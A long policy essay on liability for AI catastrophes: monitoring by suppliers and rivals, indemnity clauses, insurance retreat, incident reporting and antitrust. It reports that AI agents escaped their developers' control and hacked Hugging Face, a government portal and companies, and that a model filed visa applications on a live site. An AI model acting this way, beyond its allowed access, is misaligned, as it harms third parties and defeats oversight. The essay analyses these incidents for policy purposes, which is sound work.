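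In a lawsuit, California's Attorney General accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without enough safeguards or monitoring, misleading the public about this, and obstructing the state's investigation. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. No court has ruled on these allegations. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

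The suit names two OpenAI entities and 100 unidentified defendants but no compute provider or other supplier, so it isn't an example of collective liability. The state is suing under laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from the alleged violations, and make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each OpenAI entity, those payments would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. The court order and the loss of any profits would matter much more to a company of OpenAI's size.

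The victim had evidence the developer lacked, and this is the most important fact for peer monitoring. OpenAI ran the models on its own systems and could read their reasoning, which is more access than any supplier or rival would have. It still took about a week to find out what the models had done. Other developers may be no better prepared, since the testing organization METR has told Congress that many of them rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models in testing, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). A law that made outside firms responsible for watching a developer would require them to notice things the developer's own staff had missed.

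The incident also suggests that sharing information can be a cheaper way to monitor than inspection. The two companies identified the culprit within a day of doing so, and neither inspected the other. A host that sees strange activity from a developer's servers may prevent more harm by calling the developer than by reviewing its safety procedures once a year. But OpenAI and Hugging Face had strong reasons to cooperate at that point. An attacker's supplier might be much slower to volunteer evidence that could cost it billions of dollars.

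### Why open weights break the chain

Hugging Face's investigators first sent records of the attack to models that other companies run, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. The filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on Hugging Face's own machines. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the records to another company.

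An attacker would have the same privacy. Zhipu could not see what Hugging Face asked GLM-5.2, and it could not have seen someone using the model to plan a break-in. It could not have filtered or slowed the requests, and there was no account to close. If Zhipu had later discovered a dangerous flaw in the model, it could have published a corrected version, but nobody would have had to install it.

Under the ARCH Act's five-year rule, liability would follow the developer long after release, but almost all of its chances to prevent a catastrophe come before it publishes the model's weights. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data, test how easily others could remove the safeguards, give a few outside researchers early access, or decide not to publish the weights.

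For open weights, the rule therefore works more like a charge on publication than a reason to monitor. Suppose a release adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack, and the developer can pay at most $80 billion. Over five years, it would expect to pay about $400 million in damages, so it would publish only if it expected to gain more than that. The expected harm to the public would be about $500 million, so the developer would ignore about $100 million of it. But it would also ignore the many benefits of publication that go to other people, such as Hugging Face's investigators, so the charge could easily stop a release that did more good than harm.

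After publication, only other firms have a chance to notice an attack. An attacker who rents chips has to deal with a compute provider, and one who uses a hosted copy has to deal with the host. Making those firms liable would at least put pressure on companies that can still act, but an attacker who owns suitable hardware could avoid both.

### How AI firms compare with borrowers and nuclear plants

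Evidence from lending groups, collective punishment and industry pools suggests that five conditions make it easier for people or companies to restrain each other. AI firms differ widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Condition | Where monitoring worked | Supplier and customer, with a hosted model | Publisher and user of open weights | Rival developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Neighbors saw each other's shops, and inspectors entered every nuclear plant | Partial: one may see the requests and the other the user | None after the download | Released products and published reports, but few internal tests |
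| Power to sanction | Neighbors could shun a defaulter, and insurers or regulators could threaten a plant's operation | Strong, unless the customer can easily switch | None over existing copies | Weak: warnings, industry standards and complaints to regulators |
| Choice of partners | Borrowers in the best groups chose each other | Usually on both sides | Publisher can't choose its users | None |
| Repeated dealing | Weekly meetings and the prospect of another loan | Frequent, often daily | Usually none | Frequent competition, but seldom a contract |
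| Solvency | Shared debts were small enough to pay | Often only one side could pay much | Publisher may be able to pay, but many users could not | Several are rich, but a catastrophe could bankrupt them all |

Suppliers and customers of hosted models come closest to a lending group, and repeated dealing may help them. Catastrophes are too rare for a host to learn from them which customers are careless, but it can learn this from lesser violations. A deployer that ignores the host's warnings about users who keep seeking instructions for crimes resembles a borrower who keeps missing her weekly payment, and the host can drop it long before a catastrophe. These violations are an imperfect guide, however, because a patient attacker would try not to commit any.

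Unequal wealth is a more serious weakness. When one company is much larger than the other, as with the $80 billion developer and the $1 billion deployer, the larger one would do most of the monitoring, even though the greatest dangers may come from how it trains and tests its own models.

Rival developers meet none of the conditions well, except perhaps the ability to pay. Their expertise doesn't make up for this, because a developer may understand how a competitor's model could help build a weapon but have no access to the tests that would show whether it can. If the law made each developer pay for the others' failures without giving it a right to inspect or object, developers would be in much the same position as the members of Nasdaq Clearing who paid for the losses of a trader whose bets they could not see.

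A few rivals are also suppliers, which gives them a sanction that other competitors lack. SpaceX could cut off the computing it rents to Anthropic, but it would lose $15 billion a year in rent unless it found another customer. Even if SpaceX were liable for all the damage from a $100 billion attack, dropping Anthropic would make financial sense only if it lowered the yearly chance of an attack by more than 15 percentage points. A compute provider is much more likely to cut off a small customer, because it would lose less revenue.

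## How firms pass shared liability on or escape it

A firm that a court orders to pay for an attack may not end up bearing the loss. A contract may let it recover the money from a customer, or insurance may cover part of the bill. Its owners may have arranged the business so that the company in court has few assets. These arrangements change how much a firm gains by preventing an attack, whatever liability the statute imposes.

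### What the standard contracts provide

In an indemnity clause, one firm agrees to bear another's liability. Under the AI industry's standard contracts, suppliers indemnify their customers against intellectual property claims, and customers indemnify their suppliers against many of the claims that could follow an attack.

| Supplier | The customer covers the supplier for claims about | The supplier covers the customer for | Limit on most other claims |
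|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The customer's inputs, and use that breaks Anthropic's policies | Intellectual property claims | 12 months of fees |
| OpenAI | Use that breaks the agreement, and the customer's own applications and content | Intellectual property claims | 12 months of fees |
| AWS | Any use by the customer or its users | Intellectual property claims | 12 months of fees |

Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a deployer must pay any judgment against Anthropic that results from a user breaking Anthropic's usage policy, which someone planning a mass killing would do. OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement requires the customer to cover any claim related to an application it has built, even if nobody broke the rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has the broadest clause of the three. The 12-month limit does not apply to any of these indemnities, so a deployer could owe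 its supplier billions of dollars. OpenAI's newer terms, dated January 2026, keep the limit, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents.

The limit could also cancel much of a firm's right of contribution. Suppose a bank pays a developer $20 million a year for a model, and an attacker uses the bank's product to do $10 billion of damage. The court finds the two firms equally responsible, and the victims collect everything from the bank. The bank should get $5 billion back, but the developer would argue that the contract limits its debt to $20 million. If the court agreed, the bank would bear $9.98 billion of the loss. If the victims had collected from the developer instead, the developer could have demanded reimbursement from the bank under the indemnity.

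Courts might not enforce such terms in full. Anthropic's clause excludes claims to the extent they arise from Anthropic's own fraud, willful misconduct or violations of law. It doesn't list ordinary negligence among these exceptions, but California law governs most of these contracts, and courts there are often reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering a company's own active negligence.

Large customers can negotiate different terms. AWS's standard agreement requires customers to immediately suspend any user who breaks the rules. According to Law Insider's *Common use of Account Usage Clause in Contracts*, three contracts of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, require only reasonable efforts within a "commercially reasonable time". Under another contract, quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of Processed Customer Data Clause in Contracts*, CoreWeave has no obligation "(or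 right)" to examine customer data for information subject to specific legal requirements. Suppliers may therefore have the least right to monitor the customers that use the most computing power.

### When bargaining puts liability in the right place

Passing liability on by contract can make people safer if the liability ends up with the company that can prevent the harm most cheaply. In one contract, CoreWeave agreed to cover its customer against claims over security breaches, except those the customer caused. This makes sense because CoreWeave runs the machines.

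Suppose the law makes a developer pay for all the damage from a $100 billion attack that has a 0.2 percent chance of happening each year. Only the deployer can take a precaution that costs $60 million a year and halves that chance. The developer expects to pay $200 million a year. If the deployer took over the liability, it would take the precaution and expect to pay $160 million a year, including $100 million for damage. The developer could offer the deployer a discount of $180 million a year in exchange for an indemnity, which would leave each firm $20 million a year better off.

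This bargain works only if the deployer can pay $100 billion. A deployer with $1 billion would sign the same indemnity for a small discount and skip the precaution, because taking it would reduce the deployer's own expected loss by only $1 million a year. The developer would still expect to lose $198 million a year, so it would do better to pay for the precaution itself and check that the deployer had taken it.

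A deployer also has to know what it is agreeing to cover. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid customers to reverse engineer their services. OpenAI will share reports from security audits once a year, but these cover how well it protects customer data and don't assess whether the model could help someone build a weapon. If a rich deployer nevertheless agrees to cover all of the developer's liability, the developer loses much of its reason to make the model safer.

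Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier*, recommend letting AI firms divide liability among themselves by contract, except for harm to people who weren't party to the contract. They argue that transparency rules and independent tests would help the firms negotiate better contracts. These measures would make deployers better informed, but wouldn't give them more money or bargaining power. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that even large deployers accept liability terms they would refuse from other suppliers, because so few companies sell the most advanced models.

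### Should the law ban these indemnities?

*Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) argues that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model. Both of the institute's model bills would void certain indemnities.

The ARCH Act would bar frontier developers from making other kinds of companies cover their liability, but two frontier developers could still make such a deal. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act would void any promise by a firm in the supply chain to cover a frontier developer. Neither bill would stop a cloud company from demanding an indemnity, or a deployer from getting one from its developer. Both would also override contract terms that limit claims under them, so the bank in the earlier example would have a good chance of recovering its $5 billion.

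The Future of Life Institute seems to have drafted the ARCH Act's ban on indemnification too broadly. The ban voids any contract requiring "a person other than a frontier AI developer" to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act, and an insurance policy is such a contract. A court would probably not read the ban as outlawing liability insurance, but a legislature should add an exception for it. The institute's product liability bill avoids the problem by limiting its ban to firms in the supply chain.

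Other proposals would go less far. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, recommends that Congress combine joint and several liability with "some limitations" on powerful developers' use of indemnities. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the AI LEAD Act would make unenforceable any of developers' terms that unreasonably restrict liability.

The main objection to a ban is that it also removes an incentive for deployers to be careful. Suppose a deployer with $20 billion in assets could lower the yearly chance of a $100 billion attack by 0.1 percentage points by spending $10 million a year on screening its users. The ARCH Act exempts the deployer, so it has no reason under the Act to spend the money. If it had promised to cover the developer for attacks by its own users, screening would cut its expected losses by $20 million a year. The developer could instead require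 screening in the contract and suspend a deployer that didn't comply. Anthropic's terms already oblige customers to answer reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the service. But the developer would then have to check that the deployer was screening, whereas a solvent deployer with its own money at stake would do so without being watched.

A narrower ban could keep this advantage. Many American states restrict indemnities in construction contracts, and some void only clauses that make a subcontractor pay for the main contractor's own negligence. A similar rule for AI would let a developer make a deployer pay for harm caused by the deployer's careless screening, but not for harm caused by the model's weak safeguards.

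Indemnities from developers to deployers could help too, and both bills would allow them. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, customers lose their protection against copyright and similar claims if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A developer could offer deployers protection against claims over misuse on the same condition. Even a poor deployer would then have a reason to keep the safeguards on, because turning them off would forfeit that protection before any attack happened.

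### Insurers are pulling back

Insurance could replace some of the monitoring that companies don't do, but insurers have mostly been trying to avoid covering AI. From January 2026, American insurers could use a standard clause that excludes generative AI from general business liability policies. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions that year, according to CSIS, and state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80 percent of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse a claim because the plaintiff alleged that AI was used.

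An insurer that gets approval for the exclusion may not use it. AIG got approval but said it had no plans to use the exclusion. Ordinary liability policies still generally cover injuries and property damage from defective AI, the losses that victims of an attack would claim for. But insurers wrote many of these policies before they considered AI, so the prices don't account for such claims.

The cover that insurers do sell for AI is small compared with a catastrophe:

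| Buyer | Insurer or broker | Reported maximum |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Arranged by the broker Aon | $300 million |
| Other companies | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $50 million |
| Other companies | Armilla AI | $25 million |

OpenAI's insurance would pay 3 percent of the damages from an attack that caused $10 billion in damage. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered insuring themselves through a captive, which is an insurer owned by the company it covers. A captive holds the developer's own money, so it doesn't increase the amount available to victims.

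Some insurance policies require safety checks. Underwriters at Beazley ask about a company's AI governance before they agree to cover it. Munich Re tests a client's system, agrees on an acceptable error rate with the client and pays if the system does worse. This test measures how often the system makes mistakes on legitimate tasks, so a model could pass easily and still give an attacker a lot of help with a virus.

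Experience with cyber insurance suggests that questionnaires won't achieve much. A 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, as described by CSIS, found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow. Insurers know even less about the most dangerous AI models. The brokerage Gallagher Re warned in June 2026 that insurers cannot properly judge models that developers release only to selected customers.

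Joint liability could make insurers even more reluctant. If one insurer has sold a $50 million policy to each of ten firms in the same supply chain, a single attack could cost it $500 million. It would need to either charge more or refuse to insure several firms that use the same model. Refusing would at least give it a reason to learn which firms supply which.

If insurers refuse to cover a developer with $80 billion, it still has a strong reason to protect its own money, so the refusal isn't necessarily bad for safety. Safety suffers more when a small deployer can't get insurance, because it has little to lose and no insurer checking its practices. CSIS proposes that governments license independent bodies to verify companies' safety practices, and that Congress prepare a federal backstop for the largest losses. Verification would help insurers charge careless firms more. The backstop would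 help victims, but unless firms paid for it according to their risk, it would also weaken their incentive to prevent a catastrophe.

### Companies with little to lose

A company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. If courts treated the subsidiary as legally separate, one with $1 billion would cut the $80 billion developer's lowest yearly cost for precautions and expected damages from $200 million to $3 million, saving the owners more than any safety measure could.

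In 1990 the economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied small companies in industries that exposed workers to long-term hazards such as carcinogens. They estimated that efforts to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980. The estimate fits the theory well, but a count of companies doesn't show why people founded them, and firms in hazardous industries may have split up for other reasons.

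The most advanced developers would find it hard to escape liability by holding few assets. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars, and the company that owns the model has something valuable for victims to seize. Courts can also ignore the separation between a parent and a subsidiary when the owners abuse it, although they do so unpredictably. A fine-tuner or deployer could operate with far less money. It can rent its chips, license its model and pay out its profits every year, leaving almost nothing for victims to seize.

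The ARCH Act exempts owners without day-to-day authority over models, which sensibly protects ordinary investors. But it also rewards an owner who puts in little money, appoints independent managers and asks no questions, much as American law rewarded banks for staying out of their borrowers' waste operations. Large stakes without such authority are common in AI. Fortune cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI received a sizeable stake in CoreWeave as part of a computing contract. Such an investor can profit from a careless company while risking only the value of its stake.

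### Leaving the country or the record

A developer gains little by moving from one American state to another, because both model bills apply when a state's residents suffer the harm, wherever the developer is based. Moving abroad is a more effective way to escape liability. A court in Ohio can order a foreign developer to pay, but victims may collect nothing if the developer has no American assets and its home courts won't enforce the judgment. Because the developer could also lose its American customers, moving abroad mainly suits developers that sell little in the United States or give their models away.

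Joint liability partly makes up for this. If an American frontier developer builds on a foreign model, victims can collect full damages from the American company, which must then try to recover the foreign developer's share. The American company would have reason to ask the foreign developer for a deposit first or to test its model thoroughly. It might also switch to an American model, while attackers continued to download the foreign one.

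Someone could avoid liability altogether by publishing a model's weights anonymously. Most companies wouldn't, since they publish models to win customers and build a reputation. Anonymous release makes more sense for someone who has stolen a model, or for a hobbyist who has removed its safeguards. If victims could trace the copy to its original developer, they might still be able to sue that developer, but the person who made the copy dangerous would escape liability.

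### Why joint liability favors large firms

Firms that share liability can avoid arguing over it by merging. In the earlier example, two solvent firms split the damages from a $100 billion attack equally. Neither took its $60 million precaution, and together they expected to lose $300 million a year. A merged firm would bear the whole loss, so it would take both precautions, and its total expected cost, including the precautions, would be $220 million a year. It would save $80 million a year without writing an indemnity or inspecting a partner.

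Shared liability gives a rich developer another reason to buy a small deployer, since the developer may have to pay for the deployer's mistakes anyway. Independent deployers would find it harder to survive if suppliers demanded indemnities the deployers couldn't honor or insurance they couldn't buy. SpaceX already owns computing, models and Cursor's coding tool, so it can settle internally who bears the liability.

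The ARCH Act would discourage some of these mergers. It exempts independent cloud companies, but one that bought a frontier developer and ran its model development could lose the exemption. The bill's joint liability would still favor mergers among developers that are already liable. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act makes developers, hosts and deployers liable together, so it would give them more reason to merge.

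A merger reduces the number of independent monitors. Separate cloud, developer, host and deployer companies have three business relationships in which an outsider with its own money at stake might notice a problem, and all three disappear if one corporation owns all four companies. That corporation can see far more than an outside supplier could, and the study of parent companies under Superfund suggests that owners who may have to pay restrain their subsidiaries. But SpaceX is unlikely to cut off computing for its own Grok models, although it could cut off a customer.

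People inside a company can also miss warning signs, as OpenAI's leaders did before the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face, a separate company, reported the break-in to the police and the public. If OpenAI had owned Hugging Face, it could have treated the break-in as an internal matter.

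## Incident reporting, concealment and antitrust law

Hugging Face had little to lose by reporting a break-in that was not its fault. But if a host that might have to share the damages reports a customer's weak safeguards to a regulator, it also creates proof that it knew about them and when. Shared liability can therefore make firms wary of learning about such weaknesses and recording them.

### Why a firm may prefer not to know

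What a firm knew can count against it in an aiding claim or a negligence suit and, if it operates AI agents, under the Hawley-Murphy bill.

Suppose a rich host suspects that a customer has weak safeguards, and an inspection would confirm it. The customer earns the host $7 million a year in profit but adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. The customer has no money, so the host would have to pay all the damages if found negligent. Victims would have a 20 percent chance of proving negligence if the host never inspected, and an 80 percent chance if it inspected and ignored the result. The table shows the host's yearly cost in millions of dollars, excluding the small cost of inspection.

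| What the host does | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't inspect, keeps the customer | 2 | 10 |
| Inspects, keeps the customer | 8 | 10 |
| Inspects, drops the customer | 7 | 7 |

Under negligence, the host does best by not inspecting. It drops the customer under strict liability because it pays whether or not it knew. Courts could get the same result under negligence by treating a deliberate failure to inspect the same as ignoring a warning, so that not inspecting would also cost the host $8 million.

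Strict liability still leaves companies a reason to hide evidence after an attack, because victims have to show whose model or servers the attacker used. A host with the only log connecting its customer to the attack might owe billions if the log were disclosed. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it can often lawfully choose to keep its logs for only a few weeks. The Frontier AI Product Liability Act would make such short retention riskier for developers, since a court could hold missing records against them.

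Companies already behave this way after data breaches. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often run the investigation so that its findings stay confidential, and sometimes tell the investigators not to write a report. This leaves less evidence for people suing the company, but it also makes it harder for the company to learn from the breach. The host in the example would do the same, though interviews can't establish how common the practice is.

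### When a firm gains by telling

The right of contribution can reward a firm for bringing evidence forward. Suppose the victims of an attack collect all $10 billion of their damages from a host, and a court would normally make the developer reimburse half. If the host can produce emails in which the developer dismissed its warnings, the court might raise the developer's share to 80 percent, saving the host $3 billion. A host that expects this has good reason to put its warnings in writing.

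But a firm will disclose this evidence only after an attack, and only if it already expects to pay. A host that nobody had connected to the attack could lose $2 billion by publishing the same emails. The emails are also worth nothing in a contribution claim against a bankrupt partner. And a developer that expects its emails to be used against it in court will probably tell its customers less.

The law could reward firms for coming forward earlier, as it does with price-fixing. The first member of an American cartel to confess can avoid prosecution. Under a 2004 law, if it also helps the victims, it owes only for the harm from its own sales, without triple damages or joint and several liability. The Justice Department says applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month after it made immunity automatic for early confessors in 1993. The economist Nathan Miller found in 2009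 that the government uncovered more cartels after the change, then fewer than before it, which suggests that the policy exposed existing cartels and discouraged new ones.

A similar rule could have helped the deployer in the first $10 billion example, which had to pay $6 billion because the developer ran out of money. If the deployer had reported the developer's weak safeguards before the attack, it might owe only its own $2 billion. The victims would then lose $4 billion in compensation, so the report would have to be valuable enough to justify that loss. Firms might also report every partner as a precaution, and the regulator would have trouble finding the serious warnings among the routine ones.

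### What pilots and polluters reported

In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Dulles Airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks before. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread such warnings. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend their licenses. Pilots who report a violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, it did not involve a crime or an accident, and they have had no other violation in the past five years. NASA removes the names from the reports and publishes what it learns. It has received more than two million reports.

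Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft and training have improved too, so it is hard to know how much the reports contributed. The program protects individuals, but airlines and manufacturers can still be sued after a crash. Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI, because a description of an advanced model might identify its developer.

Environmental law has offered companies similar protection. Oregon passed the first state law protecting environmental self-audits in 1993, and more than 20 states followed. Some of these laws keep a company's audit out of court (*privilege*), and others waive penalties for violations that the company reports and fixes (*immunity*). The Environmental Protection Agency opposed privilege but had its own policy of reducing penalties. By October 1999, about 670 organizations had used that policy to disclose actual or possible violations at more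 than 2,700 facilities.

Many of these disclosures were minor. Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico, in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), found that the violations companies reported were typically less serious than those the agency found itself, and often concerned missing paperwork. In *Turning Themselves In*, an early version of their 2008 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities disclosed more when they had immunity, and also when regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Immunity seems to work best when a company fears that someone else will find the problem first.

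More audits don't necessarily improve behavior, either. A 2011 study by Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford of factories in Michigan, which has such a law, found no significant long-term effect of auditing on compliance with hazardous waste rules. An AI program modeled on these laws might produce many reports about late paperwork but few about a customer who could be building a weapon.

### AI incident reports in 2026

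AI companies were slow to report several incidents in 2026, even though the incidents involved their own models and not a partner's. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into its Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked.

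No federal law clearly requires such reports. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours. All three states define these incidents so narrowly that, according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout has clearly qualified. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials put even the Hugging Face attack below the threshold.

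These state duties fall on developers, so a host that notices that a customer's model is dangerous doesn't have to report it. Even where the duty applies, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is far smaller than the damages a report might help victims win.

The European Union requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

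In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the administration's new framework had no process for publicly reporting harm done by unreleased models. Eastland reports that on October 9 the White House's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated". The task force did not specify the consequences for companies that delay.

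Anthropic had itself reported the incident behind that warning to the government. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a model in testing filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. A company that saw a self-reported incident lead to a warning might conclude that keeping quiet was safer, unless it expected someone else to discover the problem. The task force soon put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

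By November the task force was apparently offering protection instead. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, published by Emergent, which sells AI software tools, says the task force advised federal agencies to limit, for 12 months, the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Reuters' article on the November 12 meeting, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), mentions only "options" for encouraging banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. It treats standards for AI developers as a separate subject. Neither article quotes a written directive, so it is unclear which companies would qualify or what they would have to report.

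Even Emergent's version is much narrower than the liability shield that Bessent refused two months earlier. Agencies could agree not to impose federal penalties, but a task force's advice can't remove a victim's right to sue under state law or stop a state attorney general from suing. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI already faces a private class action over the Hugging Face attack. A company that reported a dangerous partner could therefore avoid a federal fine but still give future victims their best evidence for a lawsuit.

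Congress could go further and protect companies from victims' claims, but that would also give companies less reason to be careful. *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, from the privacy group EPIC, criticizes a Senate proposal to limit major technology firms' liability. Aviation law has a better compromise. In lawsuits over a crash, neither side can use the federal accident board's conclusions, but victims can still use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI could keep a company's incident report out of court while leaving its logs and emails available to victims.

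The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already protects some of the sharing that monitoring requires. It lets companies exchange information about digital threats and shields them from lawsuits over the exchange itself. It doesn't excuse any carelessness that the information reveals, and it would not cover a warning about a customer who was trying to design a biological virus. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) gives the Act's expiry date as December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035, according to DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026).

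### What rivals may agree on

Rival developers that share information or rules also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing as automatically illegal but judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps competition.

AI developers should usually be able to share a new attack method or a way to test models for bioweapons knowledge without violating antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 includes an antitrust exemption for such sharing. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts or the sharing of customer lists or future business plans.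 Developers would have to be careful with safety data that also revealed what a competitor was about to release.

A common safety standard is lawful if it doesn't unreasonably restrict competition, but a good motive isn't enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety. Developers could probably agree to use the same outside auditors, but agreeing to delay new models would be much riskier legally.

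A hosting or cloud company can generally decide on its own to drop a reckless customer, though a monopolist has less freedom to do so. Companies that agree to cut off the same customer risk a lawsuit for a group boycott. Suppliers could warn each other about a customer, but because of this risk each would be wise to make its own decision and record its reasons.

Friedman thinks that agreements on safety practices and outside audits would plausibly pass the rule of reason if companies made them genuinely to promote safety. To remove any doubt, he would allow an explicit antitrust exemption in the law that creates his liability pool. He is probably right about audits and shared safety tools, but *Professional Engineers* makes it harder to be confident about agreements that limit what companies sell.

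AI companies have reportedly asked for much more than Friedman's plan would need. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. On September 15, days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for an exemption, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy (2026), *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thought the companies wanted barriers against new competitors.

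Government guidance may offer a middle course. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts it does not name about safety agreements between AI companies. Most opposed an exemption but favored guidance, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it expects to challenge a plan. Such letters would suit an inspection program because the companies could describe it in detail before starting it.

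### How monitoring could shut out smaller rivals

Ferguson's suspicion also applies to liability pools, because they give large companies a reason to exclude small ones. Suppose a new developer with $1 billion joins a pool with two rich rivals, and has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. Each rival would pay $49.5 billion if the disaster happened, which is an expected cost of $49.5 million a year. If the newcomer became twice as safe, it would still cost each of them almost $25 million a year. A careless developer that could pay the full $100 billion would cost them nothing. The rivals would also win customers if the newcomer left, and a court could hardly tell that motive apart from concern about safety.

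Companies have used safety standards this way before. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court rejected the main steel conduit producer's claim to immunity from the antitrust suit that followed.

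Suppliers can make exclusion even more effective. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that its competitors had influenced a gas association's safety tests, and that utilities refused to supply gas for burners without the association's seal. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. Cloud companies could face the same kind of suit if they agreed to rent chips only to developers whose rivals had certified them.

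Small developers could soon be in this position. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. If the largest developers wrote its rules, they might require audits that cost $20 million a year, a trivial sum for them but enough to bankrupt a small company with a harmless model.

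An older case shows how such a body could discipline a company more fairly. The New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private wires to two nonmember securities firms in Texas and refused to explain why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to police its members did not exempt it from antitrust law when it acted without notice or a hearing. An AI body could give a developer its reasons and let the developer appeal to a government agency. Since appeals take time, the body would also need the power to suspend a dangerous developer until the agency decided.
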